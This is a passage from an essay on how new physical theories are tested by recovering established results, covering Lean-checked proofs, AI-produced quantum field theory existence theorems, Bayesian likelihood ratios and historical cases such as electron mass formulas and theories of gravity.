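where σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 12 the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. Since the hypothesis is true, the inequality holds for every n, and a reader can understand it without any of the concepts in the proof.

The reader still has to trust the checker. Douglas (2026), in *Axioms for physical reasoning*, describes Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, as a few thousand lines of code that people can audit once and then rely on. A proof that passes the kernel establishes its formal statement, and *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) notes that nobody needs to read the proof to confirm this. Most intermediate concepts enter as definitions, which are conservative additions. An added axiom could make every statement provable, as tonk does, but a Lean command lists every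 axiom on which a theorem depends.

It also helps if someone other than the proof's producer wrote the statement. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), written before Alpöge released the proof, describes a statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Lean, with the word "sorry" in place of a proof. The checkers could compare the new theorem with that statement.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement, not any accompanying text. In September 2026 OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different proof from the paper's.

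### Why physics needs a weaker requirement

Physicists cannot demand a conservative extension, because a better theory usually contradicts the old one slightly, as Newton's theory of gravity contradicts Kepler's third law. The new theory is therefore not an extension of the old one, and combining the two would produce a contradiction, from which every statement follows.

A fully conservative theory would also predict nothing new in the old vocabulary. Relativity predicts that the clock on a GPS satellite gains about 38 microseconds a day on a clock at ground level. Newton's physics can describe the clocks and the satellite, but it doesn't imply this gain. A rule that allowed only conservative extensions would therefore have excluded relativity because of a correct prediction.

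The recovery test keeps the useful part of the requirement by restricting it to conditions that people have checked. Let E(x) be the value of an established result under conditions x, δ its accuracy and D its domain. Let N(x) be the new theory's prediction after applying the mapping. The restricted requirement is

|N(x) − E(x)| ≤ δ for every x in D

Outside D the new theory may differ by any amount.

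Approximate agreement is also weaker than conservativeness because small disagreements can add up. If a conservative extension proves a statement in the original theory's language, the original theory proves it too, however long the chain of reasoning. But if two theories agree about a clock's rate to one part in a million, their predictions for its reading can differ by about half a minute after a year. The domain therefore has to include the length of time over which people have confirmed the result.

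Mathematicians can sometimes prove the restricted requirement for the whole domain. For example, Lean could check the earlier bound on the relativistic correction to kinetic energy for every speed below half that of light, which a table of sample speeds cannot do. Lean could not check that the formula describes a real moving ball.

### Is the mathematics in physics conservative?

The mathematics that physicists use might be conservative even if a new physical theory is not. Hartry Field argued for this in *Science Without Numbers* (1980). Suppose there are exactly two cups and three plates on a table, and no cup is a plate. Then exactly five things on the table are cups or plates. One can prove this without numbers, using only phrases like "there is a cup, and another cup different from it", but arithmetic makes the proof shorter. Field claimed that mathematics in general works this way,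 so that adding it to a physical theory stated without numbers yields no new conclusions about the physical world. He therefore thought mathematics could be useful without being true.

To support this, Field restated Newton's theory of gravity without numbers. His version replaces coordinates with comparisons between points, such as which of three points lies between the other two and whether two distances are equal.

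Stewart Shapiro objected in 1983 that a physics of this kind can imitate arithmetic, because equally spaced points on a line can represent the whole numbers. Gödel's theorem then implies that there is a sentence about points that the physics cannot prove alone but can prove with set theory. Mathematics is therefore not conservative over Field's physics in the sense defined by proofs.

Field could instead count a conclusion as following if it is true in every model, and use a stronger logic that refers to arbitrary regions of space as well as to points. No proof system captures everything that follows in this logic, so an evaluator could not always prove that a conclusion follows. Critics also think the logic already contains much of the mathematics Field wanted to avoid. Shapiro's objection probably matters little to someone testing a physical theory, because the extra sentence is a coded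 claim about what the theory can prove, and it is hard to think of an instrument reading that would depend on it.

In 1953, William Craig published a theorem that appears to make unfamiliar concepts unnecessary. It applies to any theory whose axioms a computer can list, and to any part of that theory's vocabulary, such as the terms for things people can observe. Craig showed that a second theory, using only those terms, proves exactly the same statements in them as the original.

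The construction starts with a computer listing every theorem of the original theory that contains only the chosen terms: φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. The second theory's axioms are φ₁, then "φ₂ and φ₂", then "φ₃ and φ₃ and φ₃". The repetition makes it possible to check whether a sentence is an axiom. If a sentence repeats the same statement 40 times, one runs the list to its 40th entry and compares that entry with the statement. The resulting theory has infinitely many axioms and explains nothing, and scientists could find its axioms only by using the original theory.

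In Craig's theorem, the original theory is always a conservative extension of the Craig theory, even if the original is false. For example, a theory on which planets move in squares is conservative over a Craig theory that includes the square orbits. So a proof that a new theory is conservative over a simpler one is evidence for the new theory only if there is independent evidence for the simpler one.

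### Physics in a proof assistant

Physicists have begun to write their own derivations in Lean, which can uncover errors. For example, a widely cited 2006 paper on a theory with two kinds of Higgs field gave a stability condition that turned out to miss some borderline cases (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026, *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*).

They distinguish three questions: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether that statement expresses the intended physics, and whether its assumptions suit the system under study. Lean checks only the first. In their example, they define a particle by a velocity and a positive mass, define its kinetic energy as ½mv², and prove that the energy is never negative. Lean would have accepted an equally short proof if they had mistakenly defined the energy as mv².

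To catch such mistakes, Krippendorf and colleagues recommend proving that a definition has the right special cases, symmetries and limits. These proofs are in effect recovery tests for definitions, and serve the same purpose as the small tests that programmers run on new code. But a theorem named after a physical law may be trivial, because its proof only unfolds a definition that already contained the law. Similarly, one can make any gas theory yield the gas law by defining temperature to fit.

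Physical assumptions can enter Lean as hypotheses or as axioms. A theorem with a hypothesis holds for any system that satisfies the hypothesis. An axiom is available to every later proof, and two incompatible axioms would let Lean prove any statement. Krippendorf and colleagues therefore discourage adding physical axioms. *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for $R$-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026) follows this practice in ruling out certain symmetries in unified theories of particle forces. Its main results use only the three standard axioms of Lean's logic and state all physical assumptions as hypotheses.

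Douglas applies the same separation to a result that nobody can yet prove from first principles. In 1994 Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten worked out the low-energy behaviour of a theory that resembles the one for the strong nuclear force but has extra symmetries. In the simplest case, called SU(2), the answer comes from the geometry of the curves

y² = (x² − u)² − Λ⁴

where Λ sets the energy scale and u labels the possible lowest-energy states. The right-hand side is zero when x² = u + Λ² or x² = u − Λ². If u equals Λ² or −Λ², two of these solutions merge at x = 0 and the curve becomes singular. Physically, a charged particle loses its mass there.

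Seiberg and Witten reached this answer by arguments that physicists trust but that aren't proofs, since nobody has constructed the underlying quantum theory. Douglas wrote the physical assumptions as eight postulates, H0 to H7, and had Lean check what follows from them. Given a few classical theorems that Lean's library lacks, the postulates determine how the strength of the SU(2) theory's forces depends on u, except for a choice of which charges count as electric and which as magnetic. Lean also checked that when u/Λ² is very large, where forces are weak and standard approximations work, the force strength in the solution varies with u at the rate those approximations give.

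The postulates were harder to get right than the proofs. One of them required a function F, which determines the strength of the forces, to equal a known part plus a series of corrections c₁Λ⁴ + c₂Λ⁸ + …. But at a single value of Λ, one can set c₁ to the difference between F and the known part, divided by Λ⁴, and set the other coefficients to zero. Every F therefore satisfied the postulate, which placed no restriction on F. Douglas fixed it by specifying how each coefficient changes when the theory's variables are rescaled.

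Another postulate was so strict that the true theory would have failed it as first written. It required a symmetry that returns u to its starting value only after four steps. The underlying field φ does take four steps to return, because the symmetry multiplies it by i each time. But u is proportional to φ², so it changes sign at each step and returns after two. Douglas notes that textbooks blur this distinction.

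Lean can't determine whether a postulate is true, so Douglas compared computable statements with a separate numerical program in 278 checks. One set of proposed mathematical assumptions passed 62 checks at 40-digit precision, but a review by an AI model then found three gaps in what the assumptions stated. The strongest evidence for the physics is that different methods of calculating F agree, including one that adds up the corrections directly. No experiment has observed this theory in nature, so even a perfect match with those calculations would not count as recovering an established result in the sense used here.

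Choosing the definition of a quantum field theory is harder still. In March 2026 Douglas and three co-authors published a Lean construction of the simplest example, a field whose particles do not interact, and proved that it satisfies a standard list of axioms. In the blog post *Formalization of QFT?*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected that physicists have no agreed definition of a quantum field theory. He added that the chosen axioms do not fit the fields of fundamental physics, such as those of electrons and gluons.

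### Which physics do OpenAI's constructions recover?

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved the existence of several interacting quantum field theories in four dimensions. Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes the announcement, which lists quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of quarks and the gluons that bind them, and "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics". The Standard Model covers all known particles and forces except gravity. The work also includes pure Yang–Mills theory, which has gluons but no quarks. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the company left the release of the physics material to an outside group.

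That group was a committee of five physicists. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean proof matched the standard ones. A week later they said they were satisfied with the Yang–Mills result. The Lean version has about a million lines, and the written proof has 1,147 pages. The committee could accept the theorem without following the proof, and according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they did not claim to fully understand it.

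But they could not accept OpenAI's choice of theorem. In a statement on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They formulated stronger tests, which the submission passed. Such a theorem might be too weak if, for instance, a theory without interactions also satisfied it.

Woit accepts that OpenAI has produced an existence proof but disputes its importance. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit describes it as an argument from compactness, which the official statement of the Yang–Mills prize problem excludes unless one also establishes properties of the limit. Compactness guarantees that some of the approximations in a sequence approach a limit, but it doesn't establish the limit's properties. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … stays within bounds, and one can choose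 terms that approach 0 or terms that approach 1. In Yang–Mills theory, the approximations replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, and the limit is taken as the grid spacing goes to zero.

The committee's tests answer part of this objection because they check whether the limit is Yang–Mills theory. They do not prove the mass gap, which means that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero. Witten, who helped write the prize problem, told The Economist (reprinted in Mint) that the existence proof is a "very important milestone" but that a proof of the mass gap is probably far off.

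The committee released the remaining material, marked as unassessed, on 25 November. The table shows what the existence theorems cover and some of the physics that the published assessments and Woit's criticism do not derive.

| Construction | What the theorem is about | Known or expected physics not yet derived from it |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Yang–Mills | Gluons without quarks | The mass gap |
| QCD | Gluons and quarks | Light pions, the confinement of quarks, protons and neutrons |
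| SU(5) | One unified force acting on matter particles | The Higgs field, separate forces, the masses of particles |

An existence theorem proves that some mathematical object satisfies the axioms, so the axioms do not contradict each other. A recovery test would check whether that object has the properties experimenters have measured. Pions, for example, have about a seventh of the proton's mass, and nobody has isolated a quark. Woit found nothing in the QCD material about light pions, quark confinement, or particles such as the proton.

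Other evidence already suggests that QCD passes these tests. Physicists have simulated it on grids and calculated the masses of the proton and several other particles to within a few per cent. Someone would have to show that the constructed theory is the limit these simulations approximate before crediting it with their results.

The SU(5) construction is much further from known physics. In 1974, Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow used the SU(5) symmetry to combine the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces into one. The three forces are very different at everyday energies, so the symmetry has to break, and in their theory Higgs fields break it. Woit points out that OpenAI's construction has no Higgs field and no account of how the symmetry breaks. It might break in some other way, but nobody has derived this from the construction. By using the phrase "completion of the Standard Model", OpenAI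 therefore claims a recovery that the existence theorem does not provide.

*A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (2026) presents an SU(5) construction on a grid. Lean accepted all sixteen modules of its mathematics, but the paper warns that much can go wrong in physics besides a faulty deduction. It therefore includes a study of a similar construction in two dimensions as a further check.

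Adding Higgs fields would not necessarily help. The simplest complete SU(5) theory predicts that protons decay after about 10³¹ years on average, but experiments in large underground water tanks put the lifetime for the main predicted decay above 10³⁴ years. Even with a computer-checked proof that it exists, this theory could still fail the recovery test.

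## How much should passing the test raise confidence?

A pass raises confidence in a theory only to the extent that wrong theories tend to fail. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a degree of belief, gives the size of the increase. In its simplest form, the rule uses odds, meaning the probability that a theory is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if right) / P(pass if wrong)

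The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The table compares two versions of a test applied to 10,000 hypothetical theories, of which 1 per cent are right. In both versions, 95 per cent of the right theories pass. Of the wrong theories, 5 per cent pass the strict version and 90 per cent pass the lenient one.

| | Strict test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|
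| Right theories that pass | 95 | 95 |
| Wrong theories that pass | 495 | 8,910 |
| Likelihood ratio for a pass | 19 | 1.06 |
| Chance that a theory is right after a pass | 16% | 1.05% |
| Chance that a theory is right after a failure | 0.05% | 0.5% |

Most theories that pass the strict test are still wrong, because so many of the theories tested are wrong. A pass would raise the chance that a theory is right to 50 per cent only if the test let through fewer than one wrong theory in a hundred.

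In both versions, 5 per cent of the right theories fail because evaluators make mistakes. They may choose the wrong mapping, draw the domain too widely, as crystallographers did before the discovery of quasicrystals, or use an approximation that breaks down, as physicists did with massive gravity in 1970. A failure is decisive when such mistakes are very unlikely. If repeated checks have cut the chance that a right theory fails to one in 10,000, a failure on the lenient test divides the odds that the theory is right by a thousand, reducing a 1 per cent chance to about 0.001 per cent. A test can therefore be very good at refuting theories even if passing it gives them almost no support.

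The share of wrong theories that pass is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, since nobody can list all the wrong theories. Among published theories it is probably high, because authors usually check the familiar limits themselves and repair or abandon a theory that fails.

### Three formulas for the mass of a fast electron

Around 1905, physicists had three formulas for how an electron's apparent mass grows with speed, and all three passed the same recovery test. Experiments had shown that fast electrons are harder to deflect than their mass at low speed would suggest. Each formula came from a model of the electron as a tiny sphere with electric charge on its surface. The fields of a moving charge carry momentum, so the electron resists a push even if the sphere has no mass of its own.

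The models differed in what happens to the sphere when it moves. The German theorist Max Abraham assumed that it stays rigid, while the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz assumed that it contracts along its direction of motion by the factor γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Alfred Bucherer and Paul Langevin independently proposed that it contracts less and also widens, so that its volume stays the same. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, Lorentz's electron shrinks to 44 per cent of its original length, while Bucherer's shrinks to 57 per cent and becomes 32 per cent wider.

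Janssen and Mecklenburg (2004), in *Electromagnetic Models of the Electron*, derive the momentum of the fields for the two contracting electrons. It comes to lγm₀v, where m₀ is the mass at rest and l is 1 for Lorentz's electron and γ^(−1/3) for Bucherer's. Dividing by v gives the *transverse mass*, the resistance to a sideways push, which is γm₀ for Lorentz and γ^(2/3)m₀ for Bucherer. Abraham's rigid sphere has a more complicated formula. With β = v/c, it is

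m₀ · (3/4β²) · [ ((1 + β²)/2β) · ln((1 + β)/(1 − β)) − 1 ]

For small β, the three formulas become

- Abraham: m₀(1 + ⅖β² + …)
- Bucherer: m₀(1 + ⅓β² + …)
- Lorentz: m₀(1 + ½β² + …)

All three approach the ordinary mass as β goes to zero, so they all recover Newton's mechanics. In 1905, Albert Einstein reached a formula equivalent to Lorentz's from the principle of relativity, without any model of the electron. (His paper gave γ²m₀ because it defined force differently. Anyone who compared the two formulas without comparing the definitions would have seen a disagreement that did not exist.)

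The next table gives the transverse mass as a multiple of the rest mass. The last column gives the likelihood ratio in favour of Lorentz–Einstein over Abraham if an experimenter measures this multiple with a standard error of 0.01 and gets exactly the Lorentz–Einstein value. If the errors are normally distributed, this ratio is exp(d²/2s²), where d is the difference between the two predictions and s is the standard error.

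| Speed | Abraham | Bucherer | Lorentz–Einstein | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 1.004 | 1.003 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| 0.3c | 1.038 | 1.032 | 1.048 | 1.7 |
| 0.5c | 1.120 | 1.101 | 1.155 | 440 |
| 0.9c | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.29 | about 10⁴⁹⁷ |

At the Earth's orbital speed, the corrections are 4.0, 3.3 and 5.0 parts in a billion, so agreement with Newton's mechanics at such speeds could not favour any of the three over the others.

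The figure for 0.9c is unrealistically large because the calculation assumes the apparatus works perfectly. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a fault would produce the same reading whichever formula is right, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed ten.

### Kaufmann's and Bucherer's measurements

Between 1901 and 1906, the German physicist Walter Kaufmann used electrons from radium, some of which travel at about 90 per cent of the speed of light, to try to distinguish between the formulas. In an evacuated flask, the electrons passed through a small opening and then through an electric and a magnetic field before they hit a photographic plate. The two fields were parallel, so the deflections they produced were at right angles to each other. The electric deflection is proportional to 1/(mv²) and the magnetic one to 1/(mv), so together they determine the speed and the mass. Electrons of different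 speeds traced a curve on the plate.

Kaufmann's second series of experiments fitted Abraham's formula closely, and he concluded in 1902 that the electron's mass was purely electromagnetic. He also tested the rival formulas against his final series. According to *Heuristics versus Norms* (Potters, 2019), he analysed those measurements in three ways, and the Lorentz–Einstein formula performed worst each time. Kaufmann announced that the attempt to base physics on the principle of relativity had failed.

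How much this should have lowered a physicist's confidence in relativity depends on how much they trusted the apparatus and how confident they were beforehand. Suppose the data had a 75 per cent chance of favouring Abraham's formula if it was right, and a 25 per cent chance of favouring it because of a hidden error if the Lorentz–Einstein formula was right. The result was then three times as likely if Abraham was right. A physicist who had thought the two formulas equally likely should have lowered their confidence in Lorentz–Einstein to 25 per cent, but one who had started at 90 per cent should have lowered it only to 75.

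Einstein responded in roughly this way in 1907. He conceded that Kaufmann's data agreed better with the theories of Abraham and Bucherer, but thought those theories improbable because their basic assumptions were implausible. Max Planck challenged the data instead. He recalculated nine of Kaufmann's data points and found that they did not settle the question and would imply that electrons moved faster than light.

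In 1908 Bucherer repeated the test with the electric and magnetic fields at right angles, so that their forces cancelled for electrons of one chosen speed and only those got through. He used each formula to convert the measured masses into a rest mass, which should be the same at every speed. It was nearly constant under Lorentz's formula but changed with speed under Abraham's. Bucherer accepted this result, although his own formula differs from Lorentz's even more than Abraham's does.

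Bucherer's conclusion was right, but his evidence was weaker than it looked. In 1938 the American physicists Charles Zahn and Austin Spees showed that experiments like his had not been accurate enough to decide between the formulas. The fine details of hydrogen's spectrum had given the Lorentz–Einstein formula clearer support in 1917, and the first deflection experiment that was precise enough followed in 1940. The historian Michel Janssen suspects that the formula won acceptance more through theoretical arguments than through the early measurements, while Potters argues that the experiments mattered too.

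Lorentz's model of the electron and Einstein's relativity predict the same mass at every speed, so even perfect measurements of mass could not have distinguished them. Lorentz's model was wrong. Abraham pointed out that its energy and momentum gave different values for the *longitudinal mass*, the resistance to a push along the direction of motion, unless one included a non-electrical force that held the electron together. In 1911 Max Laue showed that the formula relating mass to speed holds for any self-contained static system whose laws obey relativity, whatever the system is made of. As Janssen and Mecklenburg explain, measuring how mass depends on speed therefore reveals nothing about the electron's structure.

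### Can a result support a theory if everyone already knew it?

Recovery tests mostly use results that scientists established long before the new theory, and these cause a difficulty for Bayes' rule. The philosopher Clark Glymour described it in 1980 as the problem of old evidence. Write the rule as

P(T if E) = P(T) × P(E if T) / P(E)

where T is the theory and E the evidence. Someone who is already certain of E gives it a probability of 1, with or without T. The rule then reduces to P(T if E) = P(T), so E cannot support any theory.

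In practice, scientists do count a theory's recovery of a known result as evidence for it. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the long axis of Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The modern figure for the excess is about 43 seconds of arc a century. When Einstein derived this excess from general relativity in November 1915, he and many others regarded the result as strong evidence for the theory.

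One reply, which the philosopher Colin Howson defended, is to use the probability that E would have had if nobody had known it. But it's often unclear what people would have believed in that case. Without the problem of Mercury, physicists might also have viewed Newton's theory differently.

Daniel Garber replied in 1983 that Einstein already knew the figure and learned in 1915 that his theory implied it. Standard treatments of Bayes' rule assume that people already know everything that follows from their beliefs, which nobody does. Garber's reply suits the recovery test well because, before the derivation, an evaluator doesn't know whether the theory will pass and can ask how often a wrong theory would. The likelihood ratio concerns that uncertain outcome, so it doesn't matter that the measurement is old.

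Garber's reply works only if the outcome was uncertain. If someone designed the theory to give 43 seconds of arc, it would have passed whether it was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

### Results used to build the theory

John Worrall, developing an idea of Elie Zahar's, argues that how much a result supports a theory depends mainly on whether anyone used it to construct the theory. If nobody did, the result counts fully in the theory's favour, however long people have known it. Philosophers call this property *use-novelty*. A *held-out result* meets a slightly stricter condition, because it also played no part in selecting the theory and serves only to test it.

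Mercury's orbit is a borderline case by the stricter standard. In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso calculated the effect from an earlier version of the theory and got 18 seconds of arc. Einstein later gave this as one of his reasons for abandoning that version, so Mercury's orbit may have influenced his choice of the final one. But the agreement is still impressive, because the final equations contain no number that he could have adjusted to get 43.

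Critics have objected that a result used to build a hypothesis can support it very strongly. Deborah Mayo's example is a teacher who calculates a class's average score from the students' individual scores. Those scores completely determine the teacher's hypothesis about the average, and they also show that it is true. Howson argued more generally that support depends only on the probabilities, not on the order in which a scientist thought of things.

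Worrall answers by separating a general theory from its specific versions. Fitting a constant to a measurement supports that value of the constant if the general theory is right, but does not support the general theory. For instance, the helium measurement used to calibrate the gas mapping is good evidence for the ratio of molecular energy to temperature if heat is molecular motion, but it is no evidence that heat is molecular motion. Mayo's teacher does not face this problem because nobody doubts that the class has an average.

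Howson is right that the history is not evidence in itself. It matters because an evaluator usually can't see how much freedom the theorist had. Someone who could inspect every choice the theorist made, and work out which other results the theorist could have matched just as easily, would not need to know which result came first. With an unfamiliar theory, the history may be the best available clue to how much freedom there was.

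Schurz's extreme example of fitting after the fact is explaining every event by saying that some power wanted it to happen. Such explanations fit any observation perfectly, and people have invented many incompatible ones, but they need a new wish for each event and predict nothing. Schurz would accept a new theoretical entity only if it explains several correlated phenomena, because one can then use some of them to predict the others.

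### Counting free parameters

A *free parameter* is a number or function in a theory that theorists can adjust to fit known results. Free parameters can turn the strict test from the start of this section into the lenient one. Suppose that a measurement could have had any of 20 equally likely values. A wrong theory with no free parameters has a 5 per cent chance of predicting the measured value. If adjusting a parameter lets the theory produce 18 of the 20 values, its chance of matching the measurement rises to 90 per cent.

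When a theory matches several independent results, the number that test it is roughly the number of results minus the number of free parameters. If a wrong theory has a one-in-20 chance of matching each result by luck, one with no free parameters would match three results once in 8,000 attempts. If it has two free parameters, each of which can be set to match any value of one result, only the third result tests it, and the chance rises to one in 20. A parameter that people have measured independently, such as Jupiter's mass in Newton's correction to Kepler's law, does not count as free.

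The electron models had a free parameter that one could easily overlook. If the mass comes entirely from the fields, it depends on the sphere's radius, R. For a charge e on the surface of a sphere at rest,

m₀ = e²/(6πε₀Rc²)

where ε₀ is the same electric constant as in Maxwell's equations. Nobody could measure R, so physicists chose the value that gave the known mass, about 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. The agreement with the ordinary mass at low speed was therefore a calibration, and a sphere of the wrong kind could achieve it equally well.

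Lorentz's theory of 1899 had an even more flexible parameter. He had derived a transverse mass of lγm₀ but had not yet determined l, which could depend on speed, so the formula could match any measurements of the transverse mass. If the true mass at 0.9c had been Abraham's 1.82m₀, Lorentz could have set l to 0.79 at that speed. Kaufmann's kind of experiment could test the formula only after Lorentz fixed l at 1.

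Even with l undetermined, Lorentz's 1899 theory made a prediction that had not been tested. The theory also gave a longitudinal mass of lγ³m₀, so the ratio of longitudinal to transverse mass had to be γ², or 5.3 at 0.9c. In Bucherer's model the ratio at that speed is only 3.8. Measuring both masses would have tested the prediction, but deflecting electrons sideways reveals only the transverse mass.

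A theory's flexibility depends on how many different outcomes it could have accommodated, and counting the symbols in its equations can underestimate this. For example, the curve y = sin(ax) has a single parameter, a. Yet for almost any list of positions x, however long, some value of a makes the curve pass as close as one likes to any chosen heights between −1 and 1.

### When ten successes are one success

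If a theory passes several tests, one may multiply the likelihood ratios only if the tests are independent. Otherwise, each new ratio has to take account of the earlier passes:

total ratio = ratio for test 1 × ratio for test 2 given a pass on test 1 × …

Suppose that 95 per cent of right theories and 5 per cent of wrong ones pass each of three tests. If the tests are independent, a right theory is about 6,900 times as likely as a wrong one to pass all three, and three passes raise the chance that a theory is right from 1 per cent to nearly 99 per cent. Suppose instead that 80 per cent of the wrong theories that pass the first test also pass the second, that 90 per cent of those pass the third, and that every right theory that passes the first also passes the other two. A right theory is then only 26 times as likely as a wrong one to pass all three, and the chance rises from 1 per cent to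 21 per cent.

In the extreme case, the later results follow mathematically from the first. A theory that contains Newton's law of gravity gives Kepler's three laws, the constant acceleration of falling bodies near the ground, the paths of cannonballs and the speed needed to escape from the Earth. Once an evaluator knows that the theory contains the law, each of these further successes has a likelihood ratio of 1. Recovering ten limits that follow from one equation therefore counts as passing one test, or none if the theorist put the equation in at the start.

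Recovering a whole equation can still be strong evidence if the theorist did not build it into the assumptions, because few wrong theories would produce Newton's law from unrelated assumptions. Listing the equation's consequences adds no further evidence.

Lorentz's work shows how easily the same success can be counted twice. In 1899 he asked how an electron's mass must change with speed if no experiment is to reveal the Earth's motion through the ether. In 1904 he calculated the mass of his contracting sphere and found that, with the scale factor l equal to 1, it changed in exactly that way. He took the match as a sign that real electrons were such spheres. Janssen and Mecklenburg explain that both calculations gave the same formula because both relied on laws that keep the same form for observers in uniform motion, now called Lorentz-invariant laws. Any model that obeyed such laws would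 have given the same match.

### How evidence for an old law reaches a new theory

The calculations so far treat a pass as a single event. In *Confirmation and Reduction*, Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010) instead follow the evidence through each step of a derivation. They conclude that once scientists have derived one theory from another, evidence for either supports both. Tešić sets out their analysis in detail and corrects it in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*.

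For example, the molecular theory of gases, with some assumptions about the molecules, gives the equation PV = ⅔E. A bridge law relating E to temperature turns this equation into a derived law, which in this case is identical to the old law, PV = nRT. Evidence for the old law, such as pressure readings, supports the new theory through this derivation.

Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues assigned probabilities to the links but took the bridge law for granted. They also assumed that the derived law must be false if the new theory's equation is false. Tešić objects that each then implies the other, so that they always have the same probability and the reduction runs in both directions. In Tešić's version, the bridge law has its own probability, b, and the derived law has some chance, a, of being true even if the equation or the bridge law is false. The evidence then raises the probability of the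 new theory, t, by

t(1 − t) · b(1 − a) · (p₁ − q₁)(p₂ − q₂)(p₃ − q₃) / P(E)

where P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. Each bracket with subscripts describes one link:

- p₁ is the probability of the new theory's equation if the theory is right, and q₁ if it is wrong.
- p₂ is the probability of the old law if the derived law is true, and q₂ if it is false.
- p₃ is the probability of the evidence if the old law is true, and q₃ if it is false.

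If any of these differences is zero, the evidence gives the new theory no support. Support also weakens along the chain. Suppose the first two links are 0.9 against 0.1, the last is 0.95 against 0.05, and a is 0.1. The evidence then favours the old law by a ratio of 19. Even if the bridge law is certain, the evidence favours the new theory by a ratio of only 2.9, which raises the theory's probability from 1 per cent to 2.8 per cent. If the bridge law has a probability of one half, the theory's probability rises to 2.0 per cent. Tešić proves in general that, with the other values fixed, greater confidence in the bridge law means more support for the new theory.

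The account assumes that the two theories were independent before the derivation, so that pressure readings had no bearing on whether molecules exist. The auxiliary assumptions must not imply the old law by themselves, since the new theory would then contribute nothing to the derivation. The account also treats the pressure readings as uncertain, but chemists had them long before most physicists accepted the kinetic theory, so it needs something like Howson's reply to Glymour.

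The most important value for a recovery test is q₁, the probability that the new theory's equation holds even if the theory itself is wrong. It is high when rival theories lead to the same equation. In the example where the bridge law is certain, raising q₁ from 0.1 to 0.88 lowers the ratio from 2.9 to 1.02. The same pressure readings and an equally correct derivation then raise a 1 per cent chance to only about 1.02 per cent.

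## How can a wrong theory recover everything already known?

A wrong theory can recover the established results if its errors are too small to detect in the conditions people have checked, or if two errors cancel each other. Such a theory passes the recovery test almost as reliably as a right one, so a pass is little evidence that a theory is right rather than wrong in one of these ways.

### A formula that is right at both ends

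The energy of the radiation inside a hot oven depends on the ratio x = hν/kT. Here ν is the frequency of the radiation, T is the temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. In 1900 the German physicist Max Planck found that a vibration of frequency ν has an average energy of hν multiplied by

1/(eˣ − 1)

When x is small, this factor is close to 1/x, which gives the classical energy, kT. When x is large, it is close to e⁻ˣ, the form that Wilhelm Wien had proposed in 1896. Now consider an invented rival:

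e⁻ˣ + e⁻²ˣ/x

For small x, the second term is close to 1/x and much larger than the first. For large x, the second term is negligible compared with the first. The rival therefore has the same leading behaviour as Planck's factor in both limits.

| x | Planck's factor | Rival | Rival too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.50 | 99.01 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 9.508 | 9.092 | 4.4% |
| 1 | 0.582 | 0.503 | 13.5% |
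| 5 | 0.00678 | 0.00675 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.0000454 | 0.0000454 | 0.004% |

The error peaks at 14 per cent when x is about 0.76. Infinitely many rivals of this kind exist, because adding any multiple of e⁻²ˣ to Planck's factor also leaves its leading behaviour unchanged for both small and large x.

Recovering another known law may not help. In 1879 Josef Stefan found that the total energy radiated is proportional to T⁴. The rival also gives this law, because it depends on frequency and temperature only through x, although its total is 3.8 per cent too low. A more useful check is the next term for small x, which is −½ in Planck's factor and −1 in the rival's.

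Planck first reached his formula by interpolating between the two ends of the spectrum, so a theory that starts this way can still be right. His formula was convincing because it also fitted the measurements in between.

### Theories of gravity that all contain Newton's

Two theories can also share the first term of an expansion and differ in the next. Physicists compare theories of gravity in this way with the *parametrized post-Newtonian framework*. At a distance r from a body of mass m, let U = Gm/(rc²), which is about two parts in a million at the Sun's surface. Gravity slows clocks and stretches distances, and the squares of the two factors are

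- for clocks, 1 − 2U + 2βU² + …
- for distances, 1 + 2γU + …

Newton's laws for slow planets follow from the term −2U alone, so a theory recovers them whatever its values of β and γ. The two numbers matter for light and for small changes in orbits. According to *Was Einstein Right?*, light that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 × (1 + γ)/2 arcseconds, and Mercury's orbit turns by an extra 42.98 × (2 + 2γ − β)/3 arcseconds a century.

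| Theory | γ | β | Bending of light (seconds of arc) | Extra turn of Mercury's orbit (seconds of arc a century) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 43.0 |
| Nordström | −1 | ½ | 0 | −7.2 |
| Brans–Dicke, ω = 5 | 0.86 | 1 | 1.63 | 38.9 |
| New General Relativity, k = 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.58 | 38.0 |
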